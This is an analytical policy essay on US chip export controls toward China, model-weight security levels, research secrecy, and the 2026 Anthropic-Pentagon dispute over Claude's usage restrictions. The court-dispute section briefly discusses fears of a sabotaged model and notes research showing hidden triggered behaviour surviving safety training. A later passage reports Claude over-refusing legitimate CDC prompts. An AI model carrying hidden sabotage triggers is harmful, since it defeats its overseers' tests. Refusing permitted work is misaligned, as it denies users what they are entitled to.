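The case for the controls starts with how much computing power chip sales would give China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk estimates that the sales would also more than double the computing power China has. The think tank also claims that Huawei would produce less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That claim looks too strong if Huawei's output is already near 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

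A Huawei executive has said that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the US curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's production figures.

China trails by much less in models than in chips. ChinaTalk assumes a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents and estimates that China has about 14 per cent of it, so the rest of the world has about six times as much. If compute were all that mattered, and the amount used at the frontier grows three- to fivefold a year, a sixfold shortage should put Chinese developers roughly 13 to 20 months behind. The average gap has been seven months. Chinese developers have evidently made up much of the difference in other ways, such as learning from published research and distilling US models. They may also concentrate their compute on training, while US companies use more of theirs to serve customers.

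So the controls probably give the United States some lead, but on these figures it is a matter of months. Chinese developers' preference for Western chips supports this. Epoch AI expects them to keep training on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Companies wouldn't pay smugglers' prices or rent chips in Johor if domestic ones were as good. How the United States uses the months it gains, and whether it uses any of them to be more cautious, is a separate question.

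### Whether they push China towards its own chips, efficiency and open models

Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to do without the United States. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the chip shortage to more efficient training methods, Chinese-made chips and the recent boom in open models.

The evidence is best for domestic chips. Chinese suppliers now have more than half of the country's AI chip market, according to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, and they probably couldn't have won it so fast if Nvidia had been free to sell its best products. But self-reliance was official policy in Beijing years before 2022, so the controls didn't create that goal. As Li's title indicates, the shift to domestic chips has also gone further in running models than in training the most advanced ones. DeepSeek,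 for example, said it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that some of the training had used them. But Huawei did not specify which stages of training, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Fine-tuning a finished model on Huawei chips would be a much smaller achievement than training it from scratch.

Chip scarcity doesn't necessarily help developers catch up, though it plausibly makes them more careful with compute. Developers with plenty of chips also want to save money, and once a Chinese team publishes an efficient method, a US company can apply it to far more hardware.

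The link between export controls and open weights is weaker. A company without enough chips to serve the world has a reason to let customers run the model themselves. But challengers also publish weights to win users from established rivals, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that US companies such as Meta, which had no trouble buying chips, pioneered the practice.

### Why nobody can be sure

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how fast China would have advanced without them, which no one can observe. Comparing progress before and after the controls doesn't help much. Chinese companies stockpiled chips because they expected restrictions, so the shortage came years after the rules. Washington tightened those rules partly because Chinese models were improving, so stricter controls appear alongside faster progress even if the controls slow that progress. Smuggling and chip rental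 also kept the policy from ever being fully in force as written.

The licensed H200 sales and the November rule on rented chips could provide better evidence. If the approved chips arrive and the gap closes noticeably in 2027, that would support the case for the controls. If Chinese developers lose their rented chips and still keep pace, the controls matter less than their supporters think. But both changes could happen at once, and their effects could cancel out.

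### Satellites and the cost to the exporter

Controls can also damage the industry of the country that imposes them. The usual example is American satellites. In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American communications satellite crashed just after launch. A congressional inquiry later concluded that US companies investigating Chinese launch failures had given away knowledge useful for missiles. Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's munitions list from March 1999, so selling one to a French company required the same kind of licence as selling a weapon.

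US manufacturers' average share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83 per cent before the change to 50 per cent after it, according to a 2006 article by Ryan Zelnio in *The Space Review*. In 2012, the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted the rules relaxed, estimated that the rules had cost US manufacturers $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009. The European company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites without any controlled US parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one of them for a Chinese operator in 2007. Meanwhile, China began exporting its own satellites.

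People disagree about how much of this the rules caused. The telecoms boom collapsed at about the same time, ending much of the demand for satellites. American companies had also just finished building dozens of satellites for the Iridium and Globalstar phone networks, so their share would probably have fallen anyway. European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors, and a weak euro made their products cheaper. In a 2007 Commerce Department survey, companies blamed the controls for about $590 million a year in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, less than a third of the trade group's yearly average. The satellites without US parts are the clearest evidence of harm, because their main selling point was that buyers could avoid the American rules. In 2013 Congress allowed the president to relax the controls, and most commercial satellites came off the munitions list the next year.

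Export controls have so far hurt Nvidia less than they hurt the satellite makers. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold none in China, yet its data-centre compute revenue was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs. Losing China costs Nvidia little as long as other customers want every advanced chip it can supply. If demand for AI chips fell as demand for satellites did after 2000, the loss would hurt Nvidia far more, and by then many of its Chinese customers would have rebuilt their software around Huawei's chips.

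## Secrecy, security clearances and limits on researchers

Chip controls make frontier models harder to build, but a rival can steal a finished model instead and strip out its safeguards. Companies and governments therefore want to guard both the model weights and the research behind them. Stricter protections change who may work on AI, where they work and whom they may talk to.

### RAND's five security levels

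*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a US research organisation, provides the usual scale for rating protection against model theft. It lists 38 ways of stealing a model, from cracking passwords to bribing staff, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The attack budgets in the table come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, in which China steals a leading US model.

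| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget per attack | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Multi-factor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | $1 million | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard |
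| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

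### What the highest level demands

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for SL5 so far. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which would require all work on the most sensitive models to be done on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in "enclaves" within that network, each inside a single building. Researchers couldn't write and run code freely in an enclave, because every program would first need testing and a cryptographic signature.

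The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Dean assumes that a frontier model's weights take up about two terabytes. To copy that much in two months, a thief needs a connection of about three megabits per second, no more than a video call uses. A limit of, say, one megabit per second would stretch the theft to six months, and by then the developer would probably have a better model. The same limit would let out about 20,000 words of text a second, enough for a few hundred people to use the model at once but far too little for a product with millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them cheap and very effective, while others considered them useless and harmful to legitimate work.

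Larger transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which developers may want to do when no single site has enough chips. They speculate that the sites could exchange updates once a day by courier.

Staff would fall into five tiers, and all of them would fill in a questionnaire modelled on the US government's clearance form. Staff in higher tiers would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those in the highest would accept restrictions even after leaving the company. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and always in pairs. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading US company could interact with its model weights in late 2024. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless the number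 of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Guarding ideas as well as weights

Research methods are harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A researcher can explain such a method in a short conversation. Dean considers a leak of one kilobyte of a company's best recent ideas a serious loss, though the weights contain two billion times as much data. In 2025 he thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain that kilobyte.

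Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartments, which are groups of people and files closed off from the rest of the company. At their fourth level, the company reviews publications and social media posts, restricts foreign travel and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth, no one can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, remote work ends, and staff might have to live on site. Compartments could change the direction of research as well as its speed, because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas and would no longer hear about work in other compartments.

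### How far developers are from the top level

Estimates of current security are informal, since companies don't want to advertise their weaknesses. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them broadly at SL3, which would not stop a determined state. It lists several lapses at Anthropic that spring. Configuration errors and other mistakes exposed the source code of the company's coding tool and information about Mythos Preview. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release.

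*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) goes much further, saying that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US developer. It also reports claims by insiders that states were regularly stealing model weights. Its evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews. Chinese companies would have less reason to distill US models if they routinely received stolen weights. But distillation doesn't disprove the claims of theft, because spies might not share the weights with their own country's companies.

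Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort would need about a year to get from SL3 to SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5, which would leave security weakest when the models are most worth stealing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to prevent this, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

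### What it would cost in research speed

None of these works measures how much SL5 would slow research, but the ways it would do so are fairly clear. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes researchers waiting for approval before running experiments or using new tools. They would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and would see fewer results from other teams. They might also be unable to use the newest models to speed up their own work. Replacing outside software with in-house tools would take engineers' time and could introduce new flaws, because tools with few users get less testing.

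The same security delay holds back research more as experiments get faster. If an experiment takes ten days from idea to result, a one-day security review cuts the number of experiments by about nine per cent. At AIR-10, the same experiment would take one day, and the review would cut the number by half. AI reviewers might shorten the delay, but the company would have to trust them with its security.

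Thiergart says that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" in AI. Competition makes lost productivity harder to accept. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would put it under time pressure. A government could impose the same rules on every domestic developer, but foreign competitors would remain. The burden would be lighter for a company that got most of its value from internal automated research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind.

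### Limits on people

Deemed-export rules, which apply to foreign researchers inside the United States, exempt published information and basic research intended for publication. A company that keeps more of its research secret can rely less on those exemptions. The rules currently matter more for chip technology than for AI models, because the Commerce Department has repealed its export category for model weights. The department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did in June 2026 when it cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff.

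Security clearances would exclude many more people. The US government normally grants them only to citizens, and foreigners can get at most limited access for a specific job. Thiergart also considers the process too slow for AI companies.

The leading developers depend heavily on people born abroad, although good figures for individual companies are scarce. In the think tank MacroPolo's study of authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, 38 per cent of the top researchers working at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. When Meta announced its superintelligence team in June 2025, all eleven researchers it named were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to *The New York Times*. Thiergart's informal impression was that about 70 per cent of xAI's technical staff might be East Asian, though this is weak evidence of their citizenship.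 Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at the leading US developers are Chinese nationals, but give no number in their summary.

Harris and Harris consider this a security problem because China pressures people who have family or money there. The danger is real. Thiergart mentions a Chinese engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents about chip design. But excluding foreign researchers also means losing talent. In 1950 the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of being a communist, and in 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Most Chinese researchers in the United States seem to want to stay. The Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025.

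US immigration policy has become less welcoming, only partly for security reasons. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, mainly presenting it as a way to protect American workers. The United States has also restricted its own people abroad, barring them in October 2022 from helping certain advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. American engineers left Chinese firms within days.

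China has tried to keep its researchers at home. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits may prevent leaks and poaching, but they also cut Chinese researchers off from conferences abroad, where they learn about foreign work and where Chinese and American safety researchers can meet without diplomats.

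### Nuclear fission, 1939–1946

Scientists have tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret before, but one group's refusal was enough to defeat their voluntary agreement. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, asked colleagues not to publish evidence that fission releases neutrons, which could set off a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the American groups then published too. Within days of the French paper of April 1939, German scientists were writing to their government about nuclear explosives.

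Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which US journals sent sensitive papers before printing them. Szilard and Enrico Fermi also withheld their finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed Germany, which invested far less than the United States. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

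The Manhattan Project tested a bomb about three years after it became an army programme, so strict secrecy didn't prevent rapid progress. But the project had almost unlimited money, and Robert Oppenheimer let scientists at Los Alamos talk across divisions despite the army's doubts. It also depended on foreigners such as Enrico Fermi, who was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942, the year his team completed the first reactor. Secrecy created danger at Oak Ridge, where, according to Richard Feynman's memoirs, workers stored uranium in ways that risked a chain reaction because nobody had told them what it was. They could work safely only after the army agreed to explain what they were handling.

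The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy permanent. It treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it, gave the government a monopoly on the key materials and ended most cooperation even with Britain. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested its own in 1952. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, so the act steered early research towards weapons and government projects. Secrecy also weakened outside checks. Officials concealed experiments in which doctors had injected patients with plutonium, partly to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment, and the full story came out only in the 1990s.

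Secrecy is more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, but also harder to keep. A stolen bomb design was useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Secrecy is harder to keep because AI companies, unlike the physicists of 1940, sell their work to the public, and each release shows competitors what is possible and gives them answers to learn from.

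### Cryptography, from the 1970s to 2000

In the early 1970s the NSA had a near-monopoly on advanced American cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a method for strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned an engineers' association that publishing such work might break arms-export law. At a conference that autumn, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers had advised it to protect the students. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption invention by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. By 1981 the NSA had settled for a voluntary scheme in which academics could send it papers before publication.

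The pressure barely slowed the academic field, which went on to produce the methods that secure online shopping and banking. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found the same basic ideas a few years before the Americans, but the agency kept them secret until 1997 and nobody built a business on them.

Export rules had more effect on products. In the 1990s, US companies generally had to weaken the encryption they sold abroad, often to 40-bit keys. In January 1997, a student broke one of these keys in three and a half hours. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, stopped admitting foreign students to his computing course because teaching them about encryption software might count as an export. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on the old, weakened keys.

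Outsiders also found faults that officials had missed. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let investigators decode them with a warrant. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the investigators' access.

Frontier AI should be easier to contain than encryption, which anyone with a textbook and a home computer could reproduce. The case for openness is also weaker, because strong encryption mainly protects people, while a model that finds software flaws can also help attackers. Diffie and Hellman, who came under pressure over encryption, were academics who wanted to publish, whereas the companies that the Trump administration reportedly asked to pause their code-breaking research in 2026 already keep most of their methods secret and need the government's goodwill. If they agreed, outsiders might never learn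 what work they had stopped.

### When secrecy is worth its cost

Security measures that slow research preserve a developer's lead only if they prevent enough theft to make up for the delay. As a rough illustration, suppose a US developer leads China by seven and a half months, and one theft of its weights and methods would erase the whole lead. If tighter security slows its research by 20 per cent, it loses 2.4 months of progress each year. To preserve the lead on average, the security must cut the yearly chance of such a theft by about 32 percentage points. With a 10 per cent slowdown, the required cut is 16 points. A thief with too few chips would gain less than the whole lead, which makes strict security harder to justify. But the calculation leaves out other harms from theft, such as criminals getting a model without safeguards.

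Secrecy can also hide dangers from the people who might deal with them. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris warn that Chinese spies may sometimes know more about a US developer's progress than the US government does. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the models companies use only internally get the least outside scrutiny, and that some of these models have no safeguards.

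Safety research might suffer more than capabilities research. The Apollo Research member argues that the most promising safety work probes the newest models in many different ways, which requires wide access. Studying a model's inner workings can also mean exporting large amounts of data that might reveal its weights. Independent researchers would probably lose access first. But strong security also improves safety. A truly isolated test network would have kept OpenAI's models from reaching Hugging Face in July. Thiergart thinks containment can't hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, though it could give people time to find better solutions.

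Some checks are still possible inside a closed project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative argues an anonymous employee's case until someone resolves it. She also recommends an emergency line to the top of government, modelled on a US intelligence system that cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. These channels would help with dangers that staff recognise, but they can't replace outside researchers like Matt Blaze, who found a flaw that insiders had overlooked.

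Companies can keep some things more secret than others. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* withholds some details of the company's defences from the public but shares them with all full-time employees and the board. A company that protects its weights can still publish its test results, accidents and safety methods, so outsiders can check at least some of its claims. Keeping ideas secret restricts what researchers may say to anyone, slows development more and is less likely to work. The case for strict protection is therefore much stronger for weights than for research in general.

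## From military contracts to government-run AI projects

Clearances and isolated networks still leave a company in charge of its own models. A government that wants more control can seek a say in what a developer trains and who may use the result, or start its own project. It doesn't need to own the developer, because a customer that can cut a company off from its other customers already has power over it. Soft nationalization can therefore give a government considerable control before it looks like a takeover.

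### Degrees of control

| Degree | Who decides on training | Who decides on deployment | What it needs in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company | Both sides, by agreement | Procurement law and money from Congress |
| Pressure on terms of use | The company | The government, if the company gives way | Nothing new to stop buying, but a statute to exclude a company |
| Legal compulsion | The company, with government orders first in line | The government, for its own orders | The Defense Production Act or a new law |
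| Equity stake | Managers, subject to any veto in the deal | Managers, subject to any veto | The company's consent and authority to buy shares |
| Consortium | A joint board | A joint board | Contracts and protection from antitrust law |
| Government laboratory | The government | The government | Money from Congress, within existing research powers |
| Full nationalization | The government | The government | An act of Congress and fair compensation |

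Contracts are the normal arrangement today. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public has seen little of the terms of such agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relies on records that the news site The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

Sematech is a precedent for an AI consortium. Fourteen US chip companies formed it in 1987, and the Pentagon funded half of it. Its members kept their own factories and products. An AI consortium that trained a single model would require more of its members, because they would have to share their best methods with competitors.

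Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so a government laboratory need not employ civil servants. Full nationalization is much harder. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had given him no such power. The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's AI unit would be especially hard to buy because the company has built its models into its search, phone and cloud businesses.

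### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that factories would put military orders first. An agency can place a "rated" order, which a company must accept and fill before its other orders. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, fund production, demand information from companies, and give competitors some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate at the government's request. President Biden's 2023 order on safety tests relied on the power to demand information.

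The Defense Production Act gives the president less power than its reputation suggests. The original version allowed him to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. He can still require companies to put defence orders first, but this power excludes employment contracts, so it can't stop a company's researchers from resigning. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military can't otherwise get what it needs without serious disruption. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years.

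No court has decided whether the act could make an AI developer drop its terms of use. Commerce Department rules let a supplier turn down a rated order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms. A developer could argue that it doesn't sell a model without its usual restrictions. The government could reply that the product is the same and only the contract terms differ. That reply is fairly strong for a finished model whose restrictions exist only in a contract, but much weaker for an order to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests, because the retrained model doesn't exist yet.

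The allocation power, read literally, might also let a government project monopolise AI chips, though Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

### Anthropic's two red lines

Before the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out, defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had earned a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition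 and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

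The Pentagon's best argument was that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that officials answerable to an elected president, not a supplier, should decide whether to add further limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Commanders under attack might not have time for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it.

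On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to military systems and the second that it is essential to them. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

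On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a company that made boots for the army could no longer use Claude to do its accounts. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government did not act on its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

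Negotiations continued despite the designation. The day after Hegseth signed it, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under the newer one.

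| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law from 2010 | A supply-chain security act from 2018 |
| First decision | 26 March: blocks the measures | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the company had no chance to respond beforehand, and that no law permitted the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after Hegseth had announced the outcome. According to the memo, Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. The government dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it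 has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, though it acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" in the text published by Reason (2026). It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that distrusts a model can stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles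 down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

In September, the appeals court majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing national security work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented over how the act defines a supply-chain risk.

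The technical part of the disagreement is whether the Pentagon could catch a sabotaged model before using it. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new version. But such tests can miss behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, and in 2024 Anthropic's own researchers built models whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. The fear of sabotage therefore has some basis, but it applies to every supplier of a closed model, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other. The remaining reason to single out Anthropic is distrust of the company itself, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's email.

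In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and so can contractors in their other business.

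### What the dispute changed

The dispute has changed which companies supply the Pentagon more than it has changed any company's models. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Sam Altman said the deal respected similar principles on surveillance and weapons, but Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater".

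Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that users of Maven, a military targeting and intelligence system, liked the newer ChatGPT models better and found xAI's Grok faster. He was defending his own decision, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence that they are better. The speed of the switch is better evidence that Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the military of much for long.

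Developers had been relaxing their rules on military use for years before the dispute. OpenAI dropped its general ban in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 may have more lasting influence than the sanctions. It requires an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract, so a developer that wants to set its own limits must now get an exception or give up selling AI to the Pentagon.

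There is less evidence that developers have changed what they build. GenAI.mil now offers versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for government, but Anthropic had supplied a similar product, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Such versions can help agencies avoid unwanted refusals. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

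There is also no sign that the sanctions slowed Anthropic's research. The company told Lin that they could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stayed fully in force. Her injunction blocked most of them within a month, and government lawyers noted that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Other companies may have become more cautious. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) describes significant compliance burdens across the technology sector, and trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without warning. That fear is hard to measure because companies that give in quietly leave no court record.

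Michael said the Pentagon's real mistake was depending on one model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon has less need to compel any of them. A company that refuses on principle also has less influence over what the military does, because a competitor is already in place.

### Programmes meant to speed AI up

The best-known proposal for a national AI programme came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The steps it listed were long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the top priority rating for AI supplies under the Defense Production Act. This was milder than the name suggests, because companies would have kept control of training while getting more money and priority access to parts.

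The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is closer to a government laboratory. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train models on the data, and connect the models to automated experiments. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

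The programme's first awards came to about $320 million, roughly a thousandth of US private investment in AI in 2025. That is too little to compete with the leading developers in training general-purpose models, so the programme uses their models and mainly steers AI towards energy, materials and physics. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the 24 organisations that signed up. Relying on these developers exposes the programme to political disputes. In March 2026, the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

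In June 2026 there was public talk of the government taking stakes in AI developers. The administration had already taken stakes in other industries. In August 2025 it acquired about ten per cent of Intel, using grants the company had been due to receive, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At US Steel it took a "golden share", which carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

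A government veto over releases or foreign sales would matter far more to an AI developer than a government stake of ten per cent of its ordinary shares. If the government bought new shares, it could speed development by giving the company money it needn't repay. But the government would then own part of a company it is supposed to test. Officials might hesitate to take that company's best model off the market and treat its competitors less fairly.

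### State and company in China

China also leaves most frontier development to companies, but the state has more ways to influence them. State-linked funds hold one per cent stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. Large private firms have Communist Party committees. A 2017 law requires organisations to support intelligence work, and developers must register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration. The state also invests in AI, for example through a national fund of about 60 billion yuan (some $8 billion) set up in 2025.

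State guidance can slow a developer as well as help it. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips. After repeated failures, the company went back to Nvidia's chips, and the model came out late. A purely commercial developer would probably have switched sooner or never tried Huawei's chips.

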